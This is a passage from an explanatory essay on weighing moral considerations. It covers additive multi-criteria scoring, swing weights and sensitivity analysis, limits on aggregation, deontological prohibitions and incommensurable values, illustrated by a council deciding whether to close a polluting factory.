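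The political philosopher John Rawls complained that a theory like Ross's, with no account of how to weigh its principles, is "but half a conception". McNaughton (1996), in *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?*, argues that Ross offers more guidance than his critics allow. Ross did hold that avoiding injury and keeping promises are generally more pressing than doing good. Part of this priority follows from their being separate duties at all, since a promise tips the balance whenever the good on each side is about equal. McNaughton also considers a stronger reading, on which no amount of good could outweigh a sufficiently serious promise. He finds this unattractive for promises but more plausible for the duty not to kill an innocent child. If the stronger reading is right about that duty, no finite weight can represent it when the good on the other side has no limit.

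Ross's guidance does not settle the factory case, however. With the arbitrary figures used at the start, the council had to know whether breaking its promise was worse than 50 job losses. Ross would say that the promise counts for more than a tie-breaker, but he would leave that comparison to the council's judgment.

### When an additive score fits

Decision analysts have a procedure for making that judgment. The British government manual *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009) credits Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa with the first complete account of it, in a 1976 book. They extended expected utility theory to outcomes that differ in several respects at once. Unlike Harsanyi, they didn't require those respects to be the well-being of different people, so a kept promise can be a criterion alongside lives and jobs. The procedure also doesn't convert everything into a deeper quantity such as happiness.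 Webber, in *Making Value Judgments*, a lecture for computer science students, describes the pluralist as someone who assigns comparable numbers to roads, hospitals and the arts by judging as best she can which are more valuable, "but not in terms of anything else".

Her judgments have to fit together in a particular way before an additive score can represent them. The condition is *mutual preferential independence*: trade-offs among any group of criteria must not depend on the levels of the remaining criteria. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, give the standard result. With three or more criteria, an additive score that ranks options as she does exists if and only if her judgments satisfy this condition. (There are some technical conditions too, and with only two criteria she needs a stronger one.)

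An additive score requires this condition. Suppose two options differ in jobs and headaches but cause the same number of deaths, and either both keep the promise or both break it. The terms for deaths and the promise are equal in both sums, so they cancel out and can't affect which option scores higher. An additive score therefore can't represent someone who thinks deaths or the promise should affect that ranking.

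The council's judgments about the factory could well satisfy the condition. Suppose it would accept 80 mild headaches to save one job. If that number stays the same whether the promise is kept or broken, and whether two people die or none, its trade-off between jobs and headaches is independent of the other criteria. Its trade-offs within every other group of criteria would also have to be independent of the remaining criteria. The condition still allows criteria to vary together across the options. Closing the factory both eliminates jobs and breaks the promise, but the council's trade-offs can stay the same.

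Suppose the council is sending aid after a flood and scores each shipment on vaccine doses, syringes and blankets. If the shipment has plenty of syringes, the council would give up 500 blankets for another 1,000 doses. If it has no syringes, the council would give up no blankets, since nobody could use the doses. Any weight we choose for doses will be wrong in one of these cases, because an additive score adds the same amount for 1,000 doses in both. In a workshop, this problem tends to show up when someone scoring one criterion says "it depends" on another.

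The simple cure here is to score the number of people vaccinated instead of the doses and syringes. The manual advises repeatedly asking "Why do you care about that?" until there is no further answer, and using the last answer as the criterion. Some moral considerations may still interact after this, and relabelling those won't make their scores additive.

Independence is enough for ranking options whose outcomes are certain. In that case, as Abbas (2010) notes in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, any function that puts the outcomes in the right order works. But if the factory's fumes have only an even chance of killing anyone, the council can't just multiply those scores by probabilities. The scores must also reflect how the council ranks gambles, which is why von Neumann used lotteries.

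### Swing weights for the factory

The usual way to find the weights is *swing weighting*. A swing is the move from the worst level of a criterion to the best, among the options at hand, and its weight measures how much that move matters. The British government's guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) sets out a version of the procedure for civil servants. For the factory it goes like this:

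1. Write down the worst and best level on each criterion. For deaths these are 2 and 0, for jobs lost 200 and 0, for the promise broken and kept, and for headaches 5,000 and 0.
2. On each criterion, score the worst level 0 and the best level 100.
3. Imagine an option that is worst on everything, with two deaths, 200 lost jobs, a broken promise and 5,000 headaches. Ask the council which one of these it would most want to put right. Suppose it says the deaths. That swing gets a weight of 100.
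4. Compare each of the other swings with that one. Suppose the council thinks saving all 200 jobs matters 70% as much as preventing both deaths, keeping the promise 30% as much, and sparing everyone the headaches 20% as much.
5. Divide each weight by their total, which is 220, multiply by the scores and add.

Since there are only two options, each one gets either the whole of a swing or none of it.

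| Criterion | Swing | Weight | Keep open | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early deaths | 2 to 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Jobs lost | 200 to 0 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Written promise | broken to kept | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Mild headaches | 5,000 to 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| **Total** | | **220** | **100** | **120** |

Closing the factory scores 120/220, or about 0.55, and keeping it open scores 100/220, or about 0.45, so the council should close it. If the jobs swing had a weight of 90, the options would tie, and above 90 the council should keep the factory open.

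The weights also imply other judgments we can check. The weights for jobs and the promise add up to 100, the same as the weight for the deaths. So if the headaches are the same either way, the council should value preventing both deaths exactly as much as saving all the jobs and keeping its promise. If a councillor finds that appalling, she has given at least one weight she doesn't believe, and the group should go back to step 4.

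This procedure fits Ross's view better than a fixed table of weights would. He thought that a solemn promise binds more than a casual one, so no single number could be right for all promises. The 30 is a weight for this promise, to these people, compared with these deaths. Ross would still have doubted the precision, because although he assumed that goods come in definite amounts, he didn't think we could measure them exactly.

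### Why importance needs a range

We can't say how important life is compared with jobs until we know how many lives and how many jobs are at stake, though people often try to set weights without specifying these amounts. Few people would say that one job matters as much as one life, but most would accept some tiny risk of death to save a whole town from unemployment.

Suppose keeping the factory open would cause 20 deaths instead of 2, and nothing else changes. If preventing two deaths was worth 100 points, and each death counts the same, preventing 20 is worth 1,000. We can rescale so that the largest swing is 100 again, which makes the jobs 7, the promise 3 and the headaches 2. Closing the factory then scores 102/112, or about 0.91. The weight on jobs has fallen from 70 to 7, even though the council values each job as much as before.

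If the council had settled on 100 and 70 as the "importance" of life and jobs, and kept those weights, closing would still score 120/220. Eighteen more deaths would not have changed either score. Scoring the worst level 0 and the best level 100 leaves out how far apart they are, so the weight has to account for that distance.

The British guidance makes the same point with the example of a family buying a car. Safety may matter most to them, but if all the cars on their list are about equally safe, it should have very little weight in their choice.

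### Levels in between

Scores of 0 and 100 aren't enough once the options include a compromise. Suppose the council could cut the factory to one shift, which would mean 1 death, 2,500 headaches and 80 lost jobs, and would keep the promise. If we score each criterion in proportion to the numbers, this option gets 50 points for deaths, 10 for headaches, 42 for jobs and 30 for the promise. Its total of 132 is higher than the total for closing the factory. But perhaps the first 80 people to lose their jobs would never find other work, and their losses account for 60% of the harm of losing all 200 jobs. The option then gets only 28 points for jobs, and its total of 118 is slightly below the total for closing.

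So the council has to decide how bad 80 job losses are on a scale from no losses to 200. Smith and Dyer wrote their paper after arguing about what such a judgment assumes. Smith thought that mutual preferential independence was enough to justify an additive score. Dyer pointed out that independence guarantees only that some set of numbers will add up correctly. Those may not be the numbers people give when asked what level is halfway between worst and best.

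Their example concerns a person choosing between lives of different length and quality. If we leave out her spending, which they also consider, she values a life at its quality multiplied by the square root of its length in years. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so a correct additive score exists. But if we ask her what quality is halfway between 0.2 and 1, she will naturally say 0.6. In the correct additive score, the halfway point is about 0.447, because the score depends on ratios between levels: 0.447 is about 2.24 times 0.2, and 1 is about 2.24 times 0.447.

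The mistake can reverse a ranking. Suppose we score quality on a linear scale from 0.2 to 1 and length by its square root from 0 to 50 years, and give the two scores equal weight. Six months in perfect health then scores 0.55, and eight years at a quality of 0.5 scores 0.39, but the eight years are worth twice as much as the six months by her own formula.

To add up scores of this kind safely, we have to assume that the size of an improvement on one criterion doesn't depend on the levels of the others. For her it does, since better health is worth more in a longer life. We also have to assume that "a bigger improvement" means something definite. Some economists doubt this, because no choice a person makes seems to correspond to it. Smith and Dyer quote one, Mark Machina, who said that if asked to compare the strength of two preferences, he would ask what the question meant.

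The council can avoid that objection by basing its scores on trade-offs. It could define the halfway point for jobs as the number of losses at which it would accept as many extra headaches to cut losses from 200 to that number as to cut them from that number to zero. This question is about choices, but it is much harder to answer, and Smith and Dyer observe that analysts routinely skip it.

### Why state the weights at all

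Even if a council finds explicit weights distasteful and simply discusses the factory and votes, it is still trading lives against jobs. If it votes to keep the factory open, it treats the jobs and the promise as mattering more than the deaths and the headaches. Adding up the raw figures doesn't avoid weighting either. The manual warns that people who add performance levels across criteria assume, usually without noticing, that all the criteria matter equally. JEREMY's users made a similar assumption when they rated an early death and a lost job at the same level.

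A single vote shows only which side the council thought mattered more, but several votes can contradict each other. Suppose the council keeps a workshop open, which saves 100 jobs but causes one death, and closes a quarry, which eliminates 300 jobs but saves one life. The lives and jobs are alike in every other respect. The workshop vote makes sense only if a life is worth no more than 100 jobs, and the quarry vote only if it is worth at least 300. If the council had voted the other way both times, one person would still have died, but the town would have lost 100 jobs instead of 300.

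The council might have had a good reason for treating the two cases differently, such as a promise to the workshop. If so, it can state that reason and give it a weight. Without stated weights, people may not notice that the decisions conflict, because each looks reasonable by itself.

Stated weights also let critics dispute specific judgments. If harm is proportional to the numbers, the council's figures count each death as 50 points, each lost job as 0.35 and each headache as 0.004. One death then counts as much as about 143 lost jobs or 12,500 headaches, and breaking the promise is as bad as 0.6 of a death. A resident who thinks no written promise about a factory is worth more than half a life can identify the weight she disagrees with. That would be harder if the council had said only that it had considered all the relevant factors. After a long dispute over where to put American nuclear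 waste, Keeney and a colleague recommended making every value judgment explicit, according to the manual.

### Are the weights arbitrary?

If the council had given the jobs a weight of 95 instead of 70, the factory would have stayed open. The theory doesn't determine which weight is correct. The theorem shows that steady trade-offs can be represented by a sum, but not that the trade-offs are good. A council that gave the deaths a weight of 5 could satisfy every condition of the theorem and get a coherent score.

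The council may not even have had a weight in mind before anybody asked. The manual says that analysts don't assume people start with coherent preferences, and that the procedure helps people develop them. A critic could say that the 70 was invented in the workshop and then presented as a finding. The answers may also depend on how the facilitator words the questions.

Defenders reply that the exact weights often don't matter, and that we can find out when they do. In *sensitivity analysis*, we change the weights and see whether the best option changes. In an example from the British guidance, four options have scores on four criteria. With weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15%, option A gets 85 and option C gets 78.5. With weights of 20, 60, 10 and 10%, C leads A by 83 to 82.5. Options B and D are far behind with both sets of weights. So the group can drop B and D without agreeing on the weights,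 and should spend its time on whether the second criterion deserves the extra ten points.

For the factory, changing one weight at a time gives these limits:

| Criterion | Weight given | Closing scores higher if the weight is |
|---|---|---|
| Early deaths | 100 | above 80 |
| Jobs lost | 70 | below 90 |
| Written promise | 30 | below 50 |
| Mild headaches | 20 | above 0 |

If every councillor gives the jobs a weight between 50 and 85, they can stop arguing about jobs, provided they agree on the other weights. If some say 75 and others 95, they have found what they disagree about, though they can't use the analysis to settle who is right. The range of weights that leaves the decision unchanged also narrows when several weights are uncertain at once. Raising the jobs to 82 and the promise to 40 would keep the factory open, though neither change would do so alone.

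This reply works well against the charge that the whole result depends on an arbitrary number, but less well against someone who thinks all the councillors are wrong, since testing the weights the councillors find reasonable only shows what follows from their opinions.

The last row of the table has a different problem. The headaches determine whether the factory closes, because the two options tie at 100 without them. This was also true in JEREMY, but there we could blame a crude scale, whereas here the council has chosen its weights carefully. A councillor who thinks mild headaches shouldn't affect the decision when lives are at stake could set their weight to zero. But then 5,000 headaches would add nothing to an additive score even when nothing else was at stake.

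## The case for limits on adding up

The councillor can't use a fixed weight for mild headaches if she wants to ignore them when lives are at stake but count them when they are the worst harm at stake. She needs a rule about which harms can be added together.

Other people object to adding because they think some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they produce a better total. One can accept either objection without the other. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, points out that someone could think we should cure a large enough number of headaches instead of saving a life, and still deny that we may kill anyone to cure them.

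### Should numbers count at all?

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) makes the most radical case against adding. He uses an example from Philippa Foot: we have a supply of a drug, and six people will die without it. One of them needs all of it, and the other five need a fifth each. Most people think that, other things being equal, we should save the five. Taurek thinks we have no duty to. If he had no special concern for any of the six, he would toss a coin to give each of them an even chance of surviving. He would do the same if the choice were between saving fifty people and saving one.

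Taurek first supposes that David, the one person, owns the drug. He thinks David may take it himself, because the others have no right to it and his life matters more to him than theirs do. If they told David that five deaths were worse than one, he could ask, "Worse for whom?" Taurek then supposes that the drug belongs to a friend of David's. He thinks she is allowed to care about David's survival as much as David does, and so to give him the drug. If the five deaths were bad enough to give everyone a duty to prevent them, liking David would be a weak excuse for not doing so. Taurek therefore concludes that nobody has a duty to save the five.

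If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, he would save five and let the sixth burn, because the five together are worth more to him. But he cares about a person's loss because of what it means to that person, and none of the five people would lose more than David would. He writes that "suffering is not additive in this way," and many people's minor headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone.

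The weakest step in Taurek's argument is from what David may do to what everyone else may do. *Innumerate Ethics* (Parfit, 1978) examines this step in a case where we can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. Taurek argues that the second stranger may save his own arm instead of the first stranger's life, and that we can't have a duty he wouldn't have, so we have no duty to save the life. Parfit asks whether some difference between him and us could explain why we ought to save the life even if he needn't. One obvious difference is that the arm is his, and people may be entitled to favour themselves without everyone else being entitled to favour them too.

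Taurek's view also goes further than the councillor wants. It implies that no number of headaches adds up to a death, but also that five deaths count for no more than one. Many philosophers accept his point about headaches but still think numbers should count when the harms are similar.

### Claims that are close enough

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave a well-known example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is crushed and he is getting extremely painful shocks. We can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, which would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury won't get worse if we wait. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him now, however many people are watching.

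On Scanlon's theory, an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Objections to a principle have to come from individuals, so the viewers can't combine theirs. Each can complain only of missing fifteen minutes of football, which is much less serious than Jones's complaint. In a blog post, *Philosophers and the World Cup*, Bertram (2006) doubted that Scanlon's judgment was commonly held.

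Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, tries to explain two judgments that many people make: we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one from death, but we should save one person from death rather than save any number from a very minor harm. In Voorhoeve (2015), *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, the lesser harms are paraplegia and a mild headache lasting a day. Utilitarians and prioritarians think enough cases of either harm outweigh a death, though prioritarians may require more. Someone who always gives priority to the worst-off person thinks no number of cases of either harm outweighs a death.

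Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people in which 64% thought enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death but no number of headaches could. Another 31% thought neither could, and 4% thought both could. The respondents were mainly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, and he warns that people interested in the question were probably overrepresented.

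His theory, *Aggregate Relevant Claims*, has five clauses:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if we can't satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more help would improve the person's well-being, and the worse off she would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
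5. We should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

The last clause is an additive rule. The limit comes from clause 4, which determines which claims go into the sum.

To decide which claims are strong enough to count, Voorhoeve imagines that the person with the weaker claim has to choose between satisfying it and satisfying a stranger's stronger one. She cares about herself as much as morality allows, and about the stranger only as much as morality requires. If she could then put herself first, her claim is relevant. Someone facing paraplegia may use her own resources to save her legs instead of a stranger's life. Giving up her legs would be admirable but isn't a duty. Someone facing a headache may not let a stranger die to avoid it. So claims to avoid paraplegia can be added together and weighed against a death, but claims to avoid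 headaches can't.

Like Taurek, Voorhoeve starts from what people may do for themselves, but he uses this only to decide whose claims count. Steuwer explains the test in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals* with the example of a person with a headache. We could tell her that she wouldn't have been allowed to cure it herself if that meant someone else would die, so she can't complain when we don't cure it for her.

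The test depends on how much we have to sacrifice for strangers, and people disagree about that. Taurek thought nobody had to give up an arm to save a stranger's life, but he knew that others thought otherwise. Critics also suspect that Voorhoeve designed the test to give the answers he wanted. He replies that moral principles and judgments about cases support each other, and that the test draws on our existing belief that people may favour themselves up to a point.

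The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that public health systems treat minor ailments while people are dying of serious ones, and hardly anyone protests. Voorhoeve replies that a cold can turn into a life-threatening lung infection, so in a large population some people with colds will have relevant claims. He adds that citizens may be willing to pay more for a system that covers minor ailments, in which case treating colds doesn't take money away from treating the dying. He accepts that if the budget is fixed and the ailments really are minor, the system should treat the dying first.

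### The factory without the headaches

Closing the factory would help the two people facing death and the 5,000 facing headaches, while keeping it open would help the 200 workers. The headaches therefore compete with the job losses, not the deaths, and they count only if someone may let a stranger lose her job to avoid a mild headache. Tomlin notes that clause 4 could also mean comparing each claim with the strongest claim on either side. The headaches would then not count because they are so much weaker than the claims of the people facing death.

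The council then has to ask whether the job losses are relevant to the deaths. A worker who could find another job in a month surely can't let a stranger die to keep this one. If losing her job means years of unemployment, perhaps she can. Using the swing weights from the council's workshop, we get these results:

| | Points for closing | Points for keeping open |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses irrelevant | 100 (deaths) | 30 (promise) |
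| Job losses relevant | 100 (deaths) | 100 (jobs 70, promise 30) |

Voorhoeve's theory covers only well-being, so the council has to factor in the promise separately. If the job losses are irrelevant, it should close the factory. If they are relevant, the options tie, because closing was ahead only by the 20 points for headaches, which no longer count. The council then has to reconsider how much the jobs and the promise matter.

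Suppose the council can afford only one of two filters. One would remove the fumes that kill two people, and the other would remove a smell that gives 50,000 people a headache. At the council's earlier figures of 50 points for each death and 0.004 for each headache, the additive score favors the second filter by 200 to 100. On Voorhoeve's view, the council should buy the first filter however many people have headaches. But if both filters prevented only headaches, every headache would count.

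In *The Relevance View*, Mann (2026) defends this kind of view against the objection that we can't trust our intuitions about unimaginably large numbers. The filter case doesn't need such numbers, since 50,000 people would fit in a stadium. Lowering the weight the council gives headaches, as a utilitarian might suggest, only raises the number of headaches needed to outweigh the deaths, unless the weight is zero.

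### Changing the numbers instead

An ordinary sum would not give the same results even if we counted each death as infinitely bad. Two deaths would then be no worse than one, since both would be infinitely bad, and no number of cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death. Steuwer adds that enough headaches could still outweigh other grave harms, such as paraplegia or excruciating pain.

We could instead cap how bad any number of headaches can be. Suppose n headaches count for 40n/(n + 10,000) points. The first few count for about 0.004 each, as the council wanted, but no number of them reaches 40, so they can never outweigh a death at 50 points. However, if a million people are going to have headaches anyway, a second million adds only about 0.2 points. A migraine as bad as 100 headaches would count for 0.4, so preventing that one migraine would matter more than preventing the second million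 headaches. Steuwer makes a similar objection to caps on serious harms. Once enough people are affected, saving one more person from a severe disability would matter less than curing a headache.

Voorhoeve's rule avoids both problems because whether a headache counts depends on which other claims are at stake.

### Acts that a better total doesn't excuse

Suppose David owns the drug, and the five attack him and take it. Taurek says they would be murderers. Many people who would give an unowned drug to the five agree, even though one person dies and five live in both cases. Most people also think a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to save five dying patients with his organs. Such judgments support *prohibitions*, which forbid a kind of act even when it would produce a better total. *Deontology* is the usual name for moral theories that include prohibitions.

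One reason defenders of prohibitions give is that killing someone is worse than failing to save them. The surgeon who refuses to operate leaves the five with illnesses they already had, but if he operates he kills someone who was in no danger. Another reason is that he would be using that person's body as a means to save the five. This may be why many people think it permissible to turn a runaway tram away from five people onto a track where it will kill one. Turning the tram would save the five even if nobody were on the other track, but the surgeon can't save his five patients without the other person's organs.

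Nozick also argued that we sometimes accept a loss for our own greater good, as when we have a painful tooth out, but the surgeon's patient gets nothing in return for his life. The benefit goes to other people, so it doesn't compensate him, though a large enough total may obscure this.

On the usual view, a prohibition on killing is also different from a goal of having as few killings as possible, so we may not murder one person even if a gang will murder five unless we do. Critics find this puzzling, because if killing is so bad, it seems we should want less of it. Defenders reply that a prohibition protects each person from being killed for the benefit of others, and that nobody would have this protection if we were allowed to kill one person whenever that would prevent more killings. A score that counts every killing as a bad effect therefore leaves out the prohibition, although some philosophers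 have tried to capture it by making the badness depend on who is acting.

Prohibitions look less attractive when the stakes are very high. In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) imagines a bomb that will destroy all life on Earth if its sensors detect anyone in Disneyland at noon. With ten seconds left, a sharpshooter finds that a man is still in the park. If she doesn't shoot him, everyone will die, including him. Norcross thinks shooting him clearly can't be worse than not shooting.

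*Threshold deontologists* think the prohibition on killing holds until the harm we could prevent is great enough. If the threshold is 1,000 lives, we may kill one person to save 1,000 but not to save 999. Critics say that any such number is arbitrary, and that one more life can't make so much difference. Defenders can say that the threshold is vague, like the number of hairs a man has to lose before he is bald. That is a reasonable reply in philosophy, but anyone writing a scoring function still has to choose a number.

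### Three ways to encode a prohibition

Suppose the council treats breaking a written promise as a prohibited act. It could build this into its scoring function in three ways.

The council strikes out any option that breaks a promise before scoring the rest. Closing the factory would break a promise, so it never gets a score, and the factory stays open whether the fumes kill two people or two thousand.

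The council can give violations **lexical priority** by first comparing options by how many promises they break, and looking at their scores only if there is a tie. Keeping the factory open breaks none, so it wins. As long as some option breaks no promises, this gives the same answer as removing the options that do.

A scoring system could subtract a large penalty for each broken promise, say 1,000 points instead of 30. Closing the factory still gets 100 points for the deaths and 20 for the headaches, but it loses 1,000, while keeping the factory open gets 70 for the jobs. The factory stays open unless the fumes would kill more than 21 people. This is a simple form of threshold deontology. But minor harms also count towards the threshold, because everything goes into one sum. With only two deaths, closing would still score higher if more than 242,500 people had headaches. Anyone who thinks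 only grave harms can override a prohibition therefore has to limit adding up as well.

Now suppose the council has also promised residents in writing that the fumes will stop this year. Only closing the factory will stop them, so the council will break a promise whatever it does.

| | Each option breaks one promise | One option breaks one promise and the other breaks two |
|---|---|---|
| Remove options | No options left | No options left |
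| Lexical priority | Highest score wins | The option that breaks one promise wins, whatever the scores |
| Penalty | Highest score wins | The option that breaks two wins only if it leads by more than 1,000 points before penalties |

If every option is removed, we could conclude that the council faces a moral dilemma, in which every available act is wrong. Some philosophers think such dilemmas exist, though Norcross notes that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, tend to deny it. But the council can't avoid choosing, because doing nothing keeps the factory open and breaks its promise to the residents. A programmer could restore all the options in such cases and score them normally, but the program would then treat an option that broke ten promises no differently from one that broke one.

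The council should close the factory under either lexical priority or a penalty, since closing it scores 120 points and keeping it open scores 70, before any penalties. But both methods require the council to count violations, and it isn't obvious how. A promise to 200 workers might count as one promise or 200. If it counts as 200 and the promise to the residents counts as one, the council would have to keep the factory open under lexical priority, even if the fumes would kill the whole town.

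### Small risks and small conveniences

People who always add reply to both kinds of limit that we already trade lives for convenience. Norcross points out that a national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would almost certainly save many lives each year. The main drawback would be slower journeys, yet most people don't think the country has to impose it. Anyone who does then faces the same question about a limit of 40 miles per hour, or 30, or a ban on private cars. Keating (2005), in *Pricelessness and Life*, describes the same conflict in accident law, which treats life as priceless while trading it against "goods as mundane as mere convenience".

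Norcross then asks how accepting higher speed limits differs from killing one person to cure a vast number of headaches, and rejects eight possible answers. He argues that it doesn't matter that nobody knows who the victims will be, since a governor who bombed the unknown survivors of a disaster would be no better than one who had their names. Drivers may accept the risks for the convenience, but some of the victims are children, and others die from the extra pollution without ever going near a car. He also argues that it isn't enough that speed limits only let people die. If Fred walked past a drowning baby to catch a train, so that he could deliver a headache cure to the next town, most of us would be appalled, even though he wouldn't have killed her.

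Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, makes the argument more precise with two premises:

1. It is better that one person dies than that five million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of dying.
2. It is better that five million people each face that risk than that each has a moderate headache for 24 hours.

Most people would accept a one-in-a-million risk of death to avoid a day of headache. If five million people each took that risk, five would die on average. This makes it plausible that five deaths are better than five million headaches. It is also plausible that one death is better than five. If "better than" is transitive, it follows that one death is better than five million headaches.

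Some defenders of limits reject the first premise. According to Tomlin, the philosopher Michael Otsuka argues that we shouldn't add up many people's complaints about a small risk of death to outweigh one person's complaint about a certain and serious harm. On this view, a one-in-a-million risk gives someone only a weak claim. This also explains why we can accept higher speed limits. Each person faces a slightly higher risk and each driver gets a slightly quicker journey, so the claims on both sides are weak and we can add them. The drowning baby's claim is much stronger, because she will certainly die if Fred doesn't stop.

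Discounting claims in this way means that we would save one person from certain death and let about five others die, merely because nobody knows who the five will be. It also seems to allow too much. Norcross imagines a law that requires the execution of two people picked at random from the electoral roll. Before the draw, each voter faces only a tiny risk, so small benefits to enough people might justify the law.

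A defender can answer that the law violates the prohibition on killing. Norcross replies that if killing is, say, a hundred times worse than letting die, a hundred times as much convenience would justify killing. If killing is infinitely worse, Jane may not shoot Dick, even though everyone will die if she doesn't. But someone who accepts both kinds of limit can say that only grave harms override the prohibition. Jane may then shoot Dick to prevent those deaths, while no amount of convenience justifies the executions.

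This combined view still has to specify when to measure people's risks. Before anyone knows whose baby will fall into the pond, Fred's town could adopt a rule that people carrying headache cures shouldn't stop to rescue babies. Each baby's risk of drowning would be tiny at that point, so the view might justify the rule. Once a baby is in the water, she will certainly die unless Fred stops, so the view implies that he should.

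## The case that some values share no common measure

In the factory workshop, the council gave its promise a weight of 30. A councillor who could just as well have said 25 or 40 may be unsure of the right number, but some philosophers would say there isn't one. Their objection also affects rules that limit adding up, because Voorhoeve's rule, for example, still requires someone to judge how strong each claim is compared with the others.

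### Three different claims

People who say we can't compare a life with a promise may mean that the two differ in kind, that no unit measures both, or that neither ranks above the other, yet they aren't equal. These claims are easy to confuse.

Values that differ in kind can still be ranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the example of someone who clearly prefers vanilla and takes two scoops of it over one of chocolate. She still goes without chocolate, which more vanilla can't replace. The duties Ross described also differ in kind, yet he ranked helping at an accident above keeping a trivial appointment.

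The lack of a common unit does not prevent us from ranking options. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, the philosopher Ruth Chang considers whether to spend a bonus on a new car or give it to Oxfam. There may be no unit that measures the value of both, but giving the money away could still be morally better. Chang uses "incommensurable" only for this lack of a unit, an idea that goes back to the Pythagoreans, who found that no ratio of whole numbers relates the side of a square to its diagonal. The philosopher Joseph Raz uses the word for a stronger claim, that neither option is better and they are not equally good. We use Raz's definition here.

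If values lack a common unit, we can't add them up, and Chang concludes that expected utility theory and cost-benefit analysis are at best crude heuristics. But a complete ranking without a unit is harder to get than her example suggests. If the council can rank every pair of options and its trade-offs are mutually independent, then by the theorem behind additive scores, its ranking already implies exchange rates, under some technical conditions. The council can avoid exchange rates if its trade-offs interact or if it gives one value lexical priority over another. In *Incommensurability and moral value*, Reiff (2013) goes further and denies that values can ever be comparable without being commensurable, but the possibility of lexical priority suggests that this is too strong.

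### The small-improvement argument

Raz's example is a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Suppose we could also raise the lawyer's salary slightly. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Neither the legal career nor the musical career is better than the other.
2. The legal career with the raise is better than the legal career without it.
3. The legal career with the raise is still not better than the musical career.
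4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, so the legal career with the raise would be better than the musical career. By step 3 it isn't, so the original careers are not equally good.
5. So neither original career is better, and they are not equally good. They are incommensurable.

R. Duncan Luce published a version of this argument about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa, who later helped found the scoring method the council used.

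The same test applies to the factory. When the jobs had a weight of 90, closing the factory and keeping it open tied at 120 points each. If the two options were equally good, one more job at stake would make keeping it open better. A councillor who is just as torn over 201 jobs as over 200 therefore doesn't think the options are equally good.

The steps are valid, so anyone who thinks we can always rank the careers has to question step 1 or step 3.

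### Could one career be better after all?

One career may be better by too little for us to detect, and a small raise may leave us just as uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Forrester for this explanation. It is appealing because nobody can foresee forty years of either life. It also keeps every option in a single ranking, even if we can't know all of it.

Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, objects that some choices leave little room for ignorance. Suppose you taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but it still doesn't taste better than the sorbet. The question is only how they taste to you now, and you are the authority on that. If you might have misjudged such a small change, more cream could be added. Chang thinks the same can happen when a patient compares a week of severe pain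 with a year of moderate headache.

This is good evidence that ignorance doesn't explain every case. But no councillor has the same authority over how much a promise matters, so Chang has to extrapolate from desserts to moral choices.

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, rule out gaps in the ranking on different grounds. They think the logic of words like "better" and "taller" requires that if two things are each at least as good as themselves, one of them is at least as good as the other. (The condition excludes nonsensical comparisons, such as which of two numbers is bluer.) They call this principle Comparability and think we need it to explain why many ordinary inferences seem plainly valid.

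Some of their arguments start from Strong Monotonicity, the principle that if x is good and y is not, then x is better than y. This principle threatens Raz's example. Suppose the bar for a good career falls between the two legal careers, so that the one with the raise is good and the one without it isn't. The musical career is either good or not. If it is good, it is better than the legal career without the raise, which contradicts step 1. If it isn't, the legal career with the raise is better than it, which contradicts step 3.

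*In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg, 2025) rejects the arguments from Strong Monotonicity. Someone who believes in incomparability could say that a career can be good in its own way without being better than a very different career that falls just short of being good.

The main objection to Comparability is that many comparisons involve several dimensions. The philosopher Hans Kamp gave the example of Smith, who is less quick-witted than Jones but much better at solving mathematical problems. If Comparability is true, then one of them is cleverer or they are exactly equally clever. Some particular weighting of quick wits against problem-solving would have to explain which of these is true, and it is hard to see what could make that weighting the right one. Parfit thought the same difficulty arises even for pain, when one ordeal is longer and another more intense. In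 a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl draw further conclusions from Comparability about preference, belief and choice. They grant that critics may treat these conclusions as more reasons to reject Comparability.

### Vagueness

Broome thinks the apparent gap is only vagueness. In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), he uses a theory of vagueness called supervaluation. We could draw the line between bald men and other men in many acceptable places. Each way of drawing it is a *sharpening*, and a statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. If "better" is vague, the legal career is better on some sharpenings and the musical career is better on others. The raise changes the result on a few sharpenings but not all, so neither career becomes definitely better. On each sharpening, though, one career is better or they are equally good.

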